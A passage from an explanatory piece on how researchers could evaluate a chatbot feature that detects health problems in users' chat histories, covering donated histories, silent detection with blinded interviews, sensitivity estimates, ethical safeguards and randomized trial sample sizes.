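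Cases that come through clinicians can't show how common a problem is, so a second group should come from ordinary users. Sehgal and colleagues have shown that hundreds of people will donate their chat histories, but they gave each person only one questionnaire. If donors answered short questionnaires about eating, worry and suspicion every month, researchers could see whether changes in what people asked the chatbot came before changes in how they felt. Some donors would delete embarrassing sessions before donating, and people who are becoming paranoid may be especially unlikely to take part.

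Researchers could then run the detector silently on the histories of people who had agreed to it, and interview some users it flagged and some it didn't. The interviewers shouldn't know which were which. Suppose the detector flags 300 of 10,000 users. Clinicians interview all 300 and find 90 with a serious problem, so 30 percent of the flags are right. They also interview 600 of the 9,700 unflagged users, chosen at random, and find 12 with a serious problem. That 2 percent rate implies about 194 in the whole unflagged group. The detector has therefore found 90 of the roughly 284 users with a serious problem, or 32 percent.

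The clinicians learned that the detector missed two out of three cases only because they also interviewed users it hadn't flagged. That estimate is rough because there were only 12 cases among the 600, so the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 21 to 47 percent.

A silent study raises an ethical problem because the software may flag someone who is getting dangerously ill while the assistant carries on as usual. The researchers would have to decide beforehand which signs require them to step in, and tell participants. Since orthorexia has no agreed diagnosis, they could use the interviews to record distress, physical harm and lost activities instead.

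Even if a system detects the right people, showing that its replies help them takes an experiment that randomly assigns people to different replies. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues that measured people's symptoms rather than the tone of the chatbot's replies. Adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders either used a generative AI chatbot or joined a waiting list, and symptoms fell further in the chatbot group.

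The trial shows that this kind of research is possible, but its participants had signed up for a study of their mental health, so it doesn't establish that an unrequested remark from a general assistant would work. A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat, since people on it know they are getting nothing.

For Dana's problem, a fairer trial would enroll users who had agreed to have patterns pointed out. When the detector flagged one of them, the software would randomly either answer the question as usual or answer it, point out the pattern, and ask about daily life. Three months later, everyone would complete a health anxiety questionnaire. The researchers would also record who had seen a doctor and whether anyone had delayed getting help for a real illness.

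Such a trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small benefit of 0.2 standard deviations. But if only 30 percent of the flagged users have a problem that the reply could improve, the average benefit shrinks to 0.06 standard deviations, and each group needs about 4,400 people. The two trials of anxiety screening had 918 participants in total, far fewer than this.

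A second trial could randomize whether detection runs at all, among people who had consented to either arrangement. It would capture effects that begin before the software flags anyone, such as users hiding their symptoms because they know the software monitors for them. Counting participants' questions wouldn't be enough to measure the result. If Colin stopped asking about his mole, he might have recovered or taken the question to another company's chatbot, so the researchers would have to ask him.
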